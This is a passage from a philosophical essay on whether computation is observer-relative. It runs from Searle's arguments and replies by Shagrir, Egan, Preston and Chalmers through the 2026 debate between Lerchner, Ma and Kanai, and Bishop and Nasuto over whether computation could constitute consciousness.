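Shagrir's objections concern how scientists should sort machines into kinds. Searle's claim is stronger, so the mechanists need less to answer it. They only have to show that some facts about sameness hold without an observer, and the three-way table seems to provide one. However, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) maintain in *From Maps to Metabolism* that even mechanistic accounts leave the choice of states to an observer.

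Mechanists have more trouble with relabelling. A gate responds differently to 0 volts and 5 volts, but nothing in the gate makes 5 volts mean true. Shagrir points out in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that several mechanists respond by leaving interpretation out of the theory of computation altogether. This is consistent, but the drawback is that the device in the earlier example would no longer compute addition rather than multiplication, only the structure the two share.

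### Does meaning settle the matter?

Shagrir's own view is that content, meaning what the states represent, helps to determine what a system computes. Shagrir argues for this in four steps:

1. A physical system can implement several automata at once.
2. When scientists classify the system by what it computes, they may count one of these automata in one context and a different one in another.
3. Something must therefore determine which automaton counts.
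4. At least part of what determines it is the content of the system's states.

Suppose the three-voltage gate belongs to a fruit sorter. If low and medium stand for apples and high stands for oranges, the gate computes AND. If medium stands for oranges instead, it computes OR. Replacing apples and oranges with green and red would not change what the gate computes, because the voltages would still fall into the same groups.

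Despite the apparent similarity to Searle's view, Shagrir thinks implementation is entirely objective. He also thinks brain states may have content that nobody assigned to them, whereas the content of a laptop's states depends on people. What a laptop computes could therefore be partly a matter of convention even if what a brain computes is not. Searle's argument rules out this difference because he treats syntax as observer-relative wherever no conscious agent is following the rules.

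The philosopher Frances Egan disagrees with Shagrir about the role of content. They discuss a single gate connected to a robot arm in two ways. In one arrangement, high voltages signal pressure on the sensors, and the arm moves if either sensor is pressed. In the other, low voltages signal pressure, and the arm moves only if both are pressed. Shagrir says the gate is an OR gate in the first arrangement and an AND gate in the second because of what the voltages represent. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan argues that the causal facts are enough, because specifying which voltages reach the gate and how it responds to them leaves nothing for content to determine.

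Neither answer requires anyone to watch the arm. But Egan's causal facts still allow relabelling, because we can relabel the whole robot. The first arm moves if at least one sensor is pressed, which is OR. It also stays still only if both sensors are unpressed, which is AND. These two sentences describe the same behavior, and no further fact about voltages would favor either.

### Who has to do the assigning?

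Endicott questions Searle's emphasis on what people "treat as" a 0 or a 1, because treating something a certain way can be correct. In Preston's retelling, it is correct to treat the people at a philosophy symposium as adults, and they would be adults however anyone treated them. So the fact that we treat a voltage as a symbol doesn't show that it is a symbol only because we do.

Preston replies that labelling voltages is different, because no choice of labels is the correct one. Engineers could just as well have used 0 for the high voltage and 1 for the low one. Preston means only that people must pick from a range of equally good options, not that any option will do. Searle later stressed that not every circuit can serve as an AND gate.

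Endicott also reports an anonymous referee's suggestion that having the capacity to implement a program differs from implementing it. An object has the capacity if its states match the program's, but it implements the program only if a physical store of the program interacts causally with the rest of the device. A laptop running vi passes this test, whereas a brain whose states merely happened to match vi's would fail. This gives "functioning as" a meaning that doesn't involve users, but it works only for machines that store their programs, which excludes a single AND gate.

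Preston agrees with Searle's conclusion about machines but rejects much of the argument for it. He argues that "observer" is the wrong word, because watching an electronic device makes no difference to what it computes. He also points out that pumping is intrinsic to the heart even if pumping doesn't reduce to physics.

For Preston, only "assignment-dependence" remains. Somebody must at some point have matched electronic states with 0s and 1s at the lowest level of any digital computer. Preston compares this with currency. Whether a piece of paper is money has an objective answer, but only because a central bank once gave it that status. He finds nothing similar in physics, chemistry or biology. If scientists come to describe natural systems as computing, he thinks they will have extended the concept of computation rather than made a discovery.

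One of Preston's reasons is that, without an assignment, we could not understand a device's activity or recognize it as computation. This concerns what people can know, so a defender of Chalmers could accept it and still say that the device was computing before anyone recognized it.

### A laptop with nobody left

A solar-powered laptop could still be running a chess program after the last person has died. If a machine computes only while someone regards it as a computer, the laptop would have stopped computing when that person died, even though the death changed no voltage in it. This is hard to believe, and Preston's version avoids it. The engineers made their assignment in the past, so the laptop still computes, just as a chair that nobody ever sits on is still a chair.

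Chalmers would also say that it computes, but for a different reason. Suppose that a physically identical laptop came together by chance on a planet without people. Preston's account implies that this laptop is not a computer, because nobody ever assigned anything to its states. On Chalmers's account, it implements every automaton that the first laptop does. Piccinini's position is less clear. Shagrir notes that, on Piccinini's account, a laptop has the function of computing because of its designers or users, and the chance laptop has neither. But Shagrir adds that Piccinini has more recently allowed a sense in which a system can compute without having that function.

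Searle can consistently say that hearts "intrinsically pump blood" and that functions depend on whoever assigns them, if he separates what a heart does from what it is for. A heart pumps blood whatever anyone thinks. But calling pumping its purpose, so that a weak heart is a bad one, applies a standard, and Searle counts purposes as observer-relative. "This gate computes AND" could likewise describe what the gate does or what it is for.

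We could try to define gates by their effects, as we define pumps. Suppose a component has two inputs and one output, each with two possible states. It is a gate of the AND type if its output goes into one of those states only when both inputs are in the corresponding state. The voltage gate qualifies, and so do Block's cat and mice. An XOR gate doesn't, because each of its outputs occurs for two combinations of inputs. The definition doesn't mention an observer, so people could discover that something in a brain meets it.

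However, the definition can't separate AND from OR, because whether a gate is one or the other depends on which state means true. It is also more abstract than the definition of a pump. Every pump moves a fluid, but gates of the AND type don't have to share any such effect, a difference like the one Searle draws between carburetors and computers. Searle would probably answer that a gate defined this way is only a smaller version of the vi pattern in the brain, and that people who call the pattern a computation have changed the textbook definition he was arguing from.

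## Can computation still explain a mind, or make one?

If researchers found gates of this type in a brain, wired together to match some program, cognitivists would want to say that the program explains what the brain does. Searle has two further arguments against this, one about who interprets the brain's symbols and the other about whether a program can cause anything.

### Who reads the zeros and ones?

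Searle thinks most computational theories of the mind commit the homunculus fallacy, which is to explain a mental ability by tacitly assuming a little person in the head who already has it. His typical example is the vision scientist David Marr, who described vision as a process that starts with a two-dimensional array on the retina and ends with a three-dimensional description of the world, and Searle asks who reads that description.

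The usual answer comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can replace a clever homunculus with several stupider ones, and keep going until the remaining jobs need no intelligence at all. Searle illustrates this with a computer that multiplies 6 by 8:

1. At the top level, the computer multiplies 6 by 8 and gets 48.
2. It does this by adding six to itself seven times. (Adding it eight times would give 54, a slip Searle says people often make.)
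3. It adds by converting the numbers to binary and applying a simple procedure to the binary digits.
4. At the bottom level, it follows only instructions such as "print a zero" and "erase a one".

Nothing at the bottom level requires knowledge of arithmetic. But Searle replies that someone still has to treat the physical events there as zeros and ones. This is no problem for an ordinary computer, because its user does so, but a brain has no user. Nobody thinks that a nail computes how far to travel into a board, even though we could describe it as "computing" that distance from the force of the hammer and the density of the wood.

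Dennett's strategy of breaking a task into simpler ones answers the question of how intelligence could arise from unintelligent parts, but not Searle's question of what makes those parts process symbols at all. However, Searle's reply assumes that zeros and ones need an interpreter, which his four-step argument was supposed to establish. If a gate's own responses determine its digits, as Piccinini thinks, no homunculus is needed to interpret them.

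Searle also says cognitivists admit that "only the bottom level really exists" and that the multiplication is in the eye of the beholder. He argues that if they give up the top level, they must give up the bottom one too. Endicott objects that cognitivists usually don't admit this, and instead hold that the upper levels depend on the lower ones and are just as real. He points out that the philosopher John Haugeland, whom Searle cites here, held the opposite of the view Searle describes. Haugeland thought the machine we care about might be several levels above the hardware and have nothing to do with bits.

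### Why did the letter disappear?

Searle's second argument is that programs cannot explain thinking by causing it. Cognitivists hoped they could, in the way that the germ theory of disease explains an illness by naming the mechanism that produces it. Searle argues that zeros and ones have no causal powers, because they exist only "in the eyes of the beholder", and that a running program can do nothing its hardware doesn't already do. He makes an exception for a person who consciously works through a long division, because that person's effort to follow the rules is a real cause of what they write.

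Searle sees that this leaves him with a puzzle, because people routinely explain what computers do by citing programs. For example, pressing "x" in vi's command mode deletes the letter under the cursor, while the same key in another editor, emacs, normally types an x. "The letter disappeared because the machine is running vi" looks like an ordinary causal explanation.

Searle answers first that we can infer from a pattern of events that something caused it, and can predict later stages from earlier ones. Second, if we know that somebody programmed the machine, we can refer to that person's intentions. Searle compares this to saying that a book begins with happy families, and has no long passages about a group of brothers, because it is *Anna Karenina* and not *The Brothers Karamazov*.

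The comparison with a novel overlooks that a text editor responds to its user, while a printed page stays the same whatever the reader does. From the description "It is running vi", we can learn what would have happened if we had pressed a different key, and that moving the program elsewhere in memory would have made no difference. We couldn't learn either from a list of the voltages at the moment the letter disappeared.

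This reply is based on *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993), which defends computational explanation against several critics, including Searle. Chalmers describes a computation as "an abstract specification of causal organization". His conditions for implementation also cover runs that never take place, so citing the program specifies how the parts of the hardware would affect one another, though not what they are made of, which is more than Searle's "some cause or other".

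Searle can still say that the hardware causes everything the machine does. Jerry Hobbs, in *Matter, Levels, and Consciousness*, a commentary on a related article by Searle, accepts this but denies that it matters. He thinks conscious intentions, like symbolic operations, have causal powers only when some material implements them. In his view, a program's rules really are in the machine's data structures, and the machine really follows them. Hobbs is more cautious about brains. Plant physiologists may once have found it useful to describe plants as if they acted on intentions, but the biochemistry turned out to be simple enough that they didn't need to. He thinks symbolic explanations in psychology might also prove unnecessary, or might become as well established as tissues and organs are in physiology. Cognitivism would then be an empirical hypothesis, which Searle said it could not be.

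*Cognitivism and Explanatory Relativity* (1998) also defends cognitivism but concedes more to Searle. If we already know a sleeping pill's complete chemistry and its effects on the nervous system, we learn nothing more about how it works from hearing that it is "soporific". The paper uses this example to argue that properties defined purely by their effects may be informative but don't reveal mechanisms. It therefore looks for the causal power of syntax in structural features of the brain that scientists can identify independently of what those features cause. The concession is less damaging for a program than for a pill, because a program also describes the intermediate steps and how each one depends on the last.

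The same paper finds a tension in Searle's own views. Searle holds that properties such as liquidity have no causal powers beyond those of the molecules, yet he denies that this makes liquidity causally idle. If liquidity can explain a spill without extra causal powers, then lacking such powers can't disqualify programs as explanations. Searle would have to answer that liquidity is intrinsic and programs are not. This supports Endicott's view that the causal argument depends on observer-relativity and gives no independent reason to reject cognitivism.

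Searle also makes a more practical objection, quoting a well-known 1959 study of the frog's visual system. The study describes nerve fibres that keep firing when a sharp edge moves into view and then stays still. Searle says that nobody responds to this description by calling it mere hardware and asking which program the frog is running. He is right that the study mentions no program. But the passage he quotes also says that the fibre fires whatever the shape of the edge or the size of the object. This describes what would happen under different conditions, and it leaves out the chemistry. The example therefore counts against looking for a program in every neural process, but not against explaining the brain through abstract causal patterns.

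Searle's last objection compares what a computational model of vision and a brain produce when a car approaches. The model eventually prints a sentence such as "There is a car coming toward me", while the brain produces a conscious visual experience, which Searle describes as being as specific and concrete as a hurricane. A good explanation of the model's output might still leave out the experience, and the argument has revived over this point.

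### Lerchner's mapmaker

In March 2026, Alexander Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argued that no computation could ever amount to consciousness. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, though the paper gives his own views. His target is computational functionalism, the view that being conscious consists in running the right computation. His main argument runs as follows:

1. To describe a machine as computing, we must match its physical states with abstract ones.
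2. The abstract states are concepts, such as "red", and a concept exists only in a being that has formed it from experience.
3. Nothing in the machine links a voltage to a concept, so the matching also depends on such a being, whom Lerchner calls the "mapmaker".
4. Computation therefore presupposes experience and cannot produce it.

Functionalists place computation between physics and consciousness, but Lerchner places it last. In Lerchner's account, physics gives rise to consciousness, conscious beings form concepts, and they then assign symbols to those concepts.

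Lerchner illustrates the third step with a device that goes through a fixed sequence of voltages. The sequence represents Beethoven's Fifth Symphony under one key and stock prices under another. He accepts that a transistor can settle at 5 volts without anyone's help, and he calls this "discretization". Treating the 5 volts as a "1" is a separate act, "alphabetization", which only a mapmaker can perform. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but the computational description omits it if the mapmaker has assigned both voltages to the same symbol.

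Much of this repeats Searle, although Lerchner cites only Searle's 1980 paper on the Chinese room. Both hold that people assign computation to physical processes, and that the physics alone causes what happens. Lerchner writes that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts. Both also distinguish simulating a process from carrying it out. For example, a graphics chip can simulate photosynthesis perfectly without making any glucose.

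Searle used the Chinese room to argue that a program could not be a mind, while Lerchner tries to reach that conclusion from the observer's role in computation. He also thinks his argument lets us judge AI systems without a finished theory of consciousness. If he is right, even a highly capable AI would be a tool, and the program it runs would give nobody a reason to worry about its welfare.

The second step of Lerchner's argument is the most doubtful. Block's table defined the states of his odd-even counter entirely by their relations. Someone needs concepts to write such a table, but it isn't obvious that a device needs anyone's concepts to have states related in that way.

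Lerchner also argues that if running a program gave a robot experiences, its chip would have to be capable of consciousness through its material properties alone, whatever program it ran. This doesn't follow. A chip running vi differs physically from the same chip running emacs, both in the charges stored in its memory and in how it would respond to the next keystroke. A functionalist can say that experience depends on such physical differences.

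### Labels, partitions and grain

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (June 2026), Ma and Kanai replied that Lerchner had conflated several kinds of choice. They agree that the voltages no more represent Beethoven than stock prices, and that consciousness can't depend on which label someone picks. But researchers who describe a system also make two other choices.

| Choice | Example | Can it be wrong about the system? |
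|---|---|---|
| Labels | Whether to read a voltage sequence as music or as stock prices | No. Every label fits the same behavior. |
| Partition: the system's boundary, its variables and the interventions to consider | Whether to describe neurons by their firing rates or their membrane potentials | Yes. Interventions may fail to have the predicted effects. |
| Grain: the level of detail | Whether to analyse the system in finer or coarser states | Yes. Different grains give different predictions about interventions. |

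An intervention here means changing one of the system's variables and seeing what follows. Renaming a variable doesn't count as one, because it changes nothing the system does. This is why Ma and Kanai say that a choice of partition or grain can be empirically wrong, but a label can't.

They then set two conditions for any computational property that could matter to consciousness. First, the property must stay the same under every relabelling that preserves the system's dynamics, just as a triangle keeps its angles when we swap the x- and y-axes. Second, it must belong to an organized set of possible states in which the variables constrain one another, and this organization must show up in how the system responds to interventions. A recording fails the second condition because changing an intermediate state doesn't have the effects it would have had in the original system. The strip of two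 metals that bends in some thermostats also fails it. The strip responds reliably to heat, but at that level of description it has only one variable.

A small network that settles into stored patterns meets both conditions. Ma and Kanai don't think such a network is conscious, because their conditions are necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. They want to show only that some computational properties are not observer-relative.

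With Shagrir's three-voltage gate, the AND and OR groupings both predict its behavior correctly, so the fact that groupings can be wrong doesn't help us choose between them. We need a way to select the grain, and one measure that Ma and Kanai mention is effective information. We can calculate it here by setting the inputs to every combination equally often and measuring how much knowing them reduces our uncertainty about the output. With three ranges, one of the nine combinations gives a low output, one gives a high output and seven give a medium output, for about 0.99 bits. With either two-way grouping, three of the four combinations give one output and the fourth gives the other, for about 0.81 bits. The measure therefore favors the three-way description over both AND and OR, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's labels.

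Other choices do affect the result, including our decisions to start from three voltage ranges, give every combination equal weight and use this measure rather than its rivals. Ma and Kanai concede that a system doesn't select its own partition and that the right measure depends partly on what one takes consciousness to be. They reply that these are theoretical commitments, which researchers can test and revise. That reply is reasonable for partitions but weaker for the measure, because a theory of consciousness is much harder to test than a prediction about a circuit.

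### Can a mechanism do without an observer?

Bishop and Nasuto side with Lerchner. They discuss mechanistic accounts of computation, in which a system's causal organization determines what it computes, as Ma and Kanai also hold. Bishop and Nasuto accept that such accounts limit what an observer can say a system computes, but they deny that the accounts make the observer unnecessary.

One of these accounts requires each part of a computational model to correspond to a part of the brain's mechanism. Bishop and Nasuto reply that this makes the model an accurate description of the mechanism but doesn't make the computation intrinsic to it. Another account, from the philosopher Marcin Miłkowski, holds that natural selection gave the mechanism its function, so no engineer has to. Bishop and Nasuto answer that selection favors mechanisms that help an organism survive, but doesn't determine what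 counts as an input, an output or a computational step. They point to a logic gate that computes AND or OR depending on which voltage counts as true.

That example shows only that labels can be chosen freely, which Ma and Kanai had already granted. Bishop and Nasuto themselves note that more complex systems allow fewer consistent readings, though they insist that some choice among them always remains.

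Bishop and Nasuto also have a more general argument. If two physically different systems perform the same computation, the computation must be something they share, and so an abstract type. Considering mechanisms makes the type narrower, but somebody still has to decide which systems belong to it. This argument also counts against their own view. They think consciousness depends on metabolism, particularly on how a living thing continually produces and maintains its own parts. Oak trees and whales both do this with very different bodies, so self-maintenance is an abstract type too. Bishop and Nasuto call it a physical property that scientists can investigate, but Ma and Kanai can say the same about causal organization.

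Bishop and Nasuto also describe a robot, built by Nasuto and colleagues, that was controlled by a culture of living rat neurons. It showed no sign of understanding or agency, and they conclude that neural tissue is not enough for either without the metabolism of a whole organism. A functionalist would have expected the same result, because the culture lacked the organization of a rat's brain as well as a rat's body.

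### The missing premise

Lerchner starts from a claim about descriptions and ends with a claim about minds. Bishop and Nasuto defend this step, and Ma and Kanai reject it. Written out, the reasoning is:

1. Describing a system as computing requires an observer.
2. The structure that this description picks out exists only in relation to an observer.
3. A conscious mind does not depend on an outside observer in this way.
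4. That structure therefore cannot constitute a conscious mind.

The second line is the premise needed for the step, but it doesn't follow from the first. Describing a stone as weighing two kilograms also requires someone with a system of units, but the stone's weight doesn't depend on that person. The premise is true of labels but much less plausible for causal patterns. Searle himself allowed that researchers might discover in his brain the pattern of a program such as vi, which counts against the premise.

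Searle could say that the pattern becomes a computation only when someone treats it as one. A functionalist could then stop calling it a computation and claim that the pattern itself constitutes the mind. Ma and Kanai anticipate this and note that readers who reserve "computation" for symbols with an outside interpreter may see their view as a different position.

Functionalism would also fail if a mind depended on particular physical powers, and no pattern that different materials can share were enough. This objection doesn't involve observers. Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, comes close to it when he argues that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it. Chalmers disagrees. He accepts that a machine could run the same computation as a stomach without digesting anything, but he thinks minds are different because a system has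 a mind by virtue of its causal organization. Ma and Kanai say that making glucose requires the right chemistry, and they leave open whether consciousness is like that.

Neither Searle nor Lerchner thinks the powers needed for a mind must be biological. In a 1980 passage that Bishop and Nasuto quote, Searle says a machine could think if it had internal causal powers equivalent to those of a brain. Lerchner allows that an artificial system could be conscious because of its "specific physical constitution", though never because of its program. But a chip's causal organization is part of its physical constitution. To rule out a chip organized like a brain, Searle and Lerchner would have to say which physical power it lacks, and the observer-relativity of symbols doesn't identify one. Bishop and Nasuto name metabolism as a candidate, but defending it requires the kind of theory of consciousness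 that Lerchner hoped to do without.
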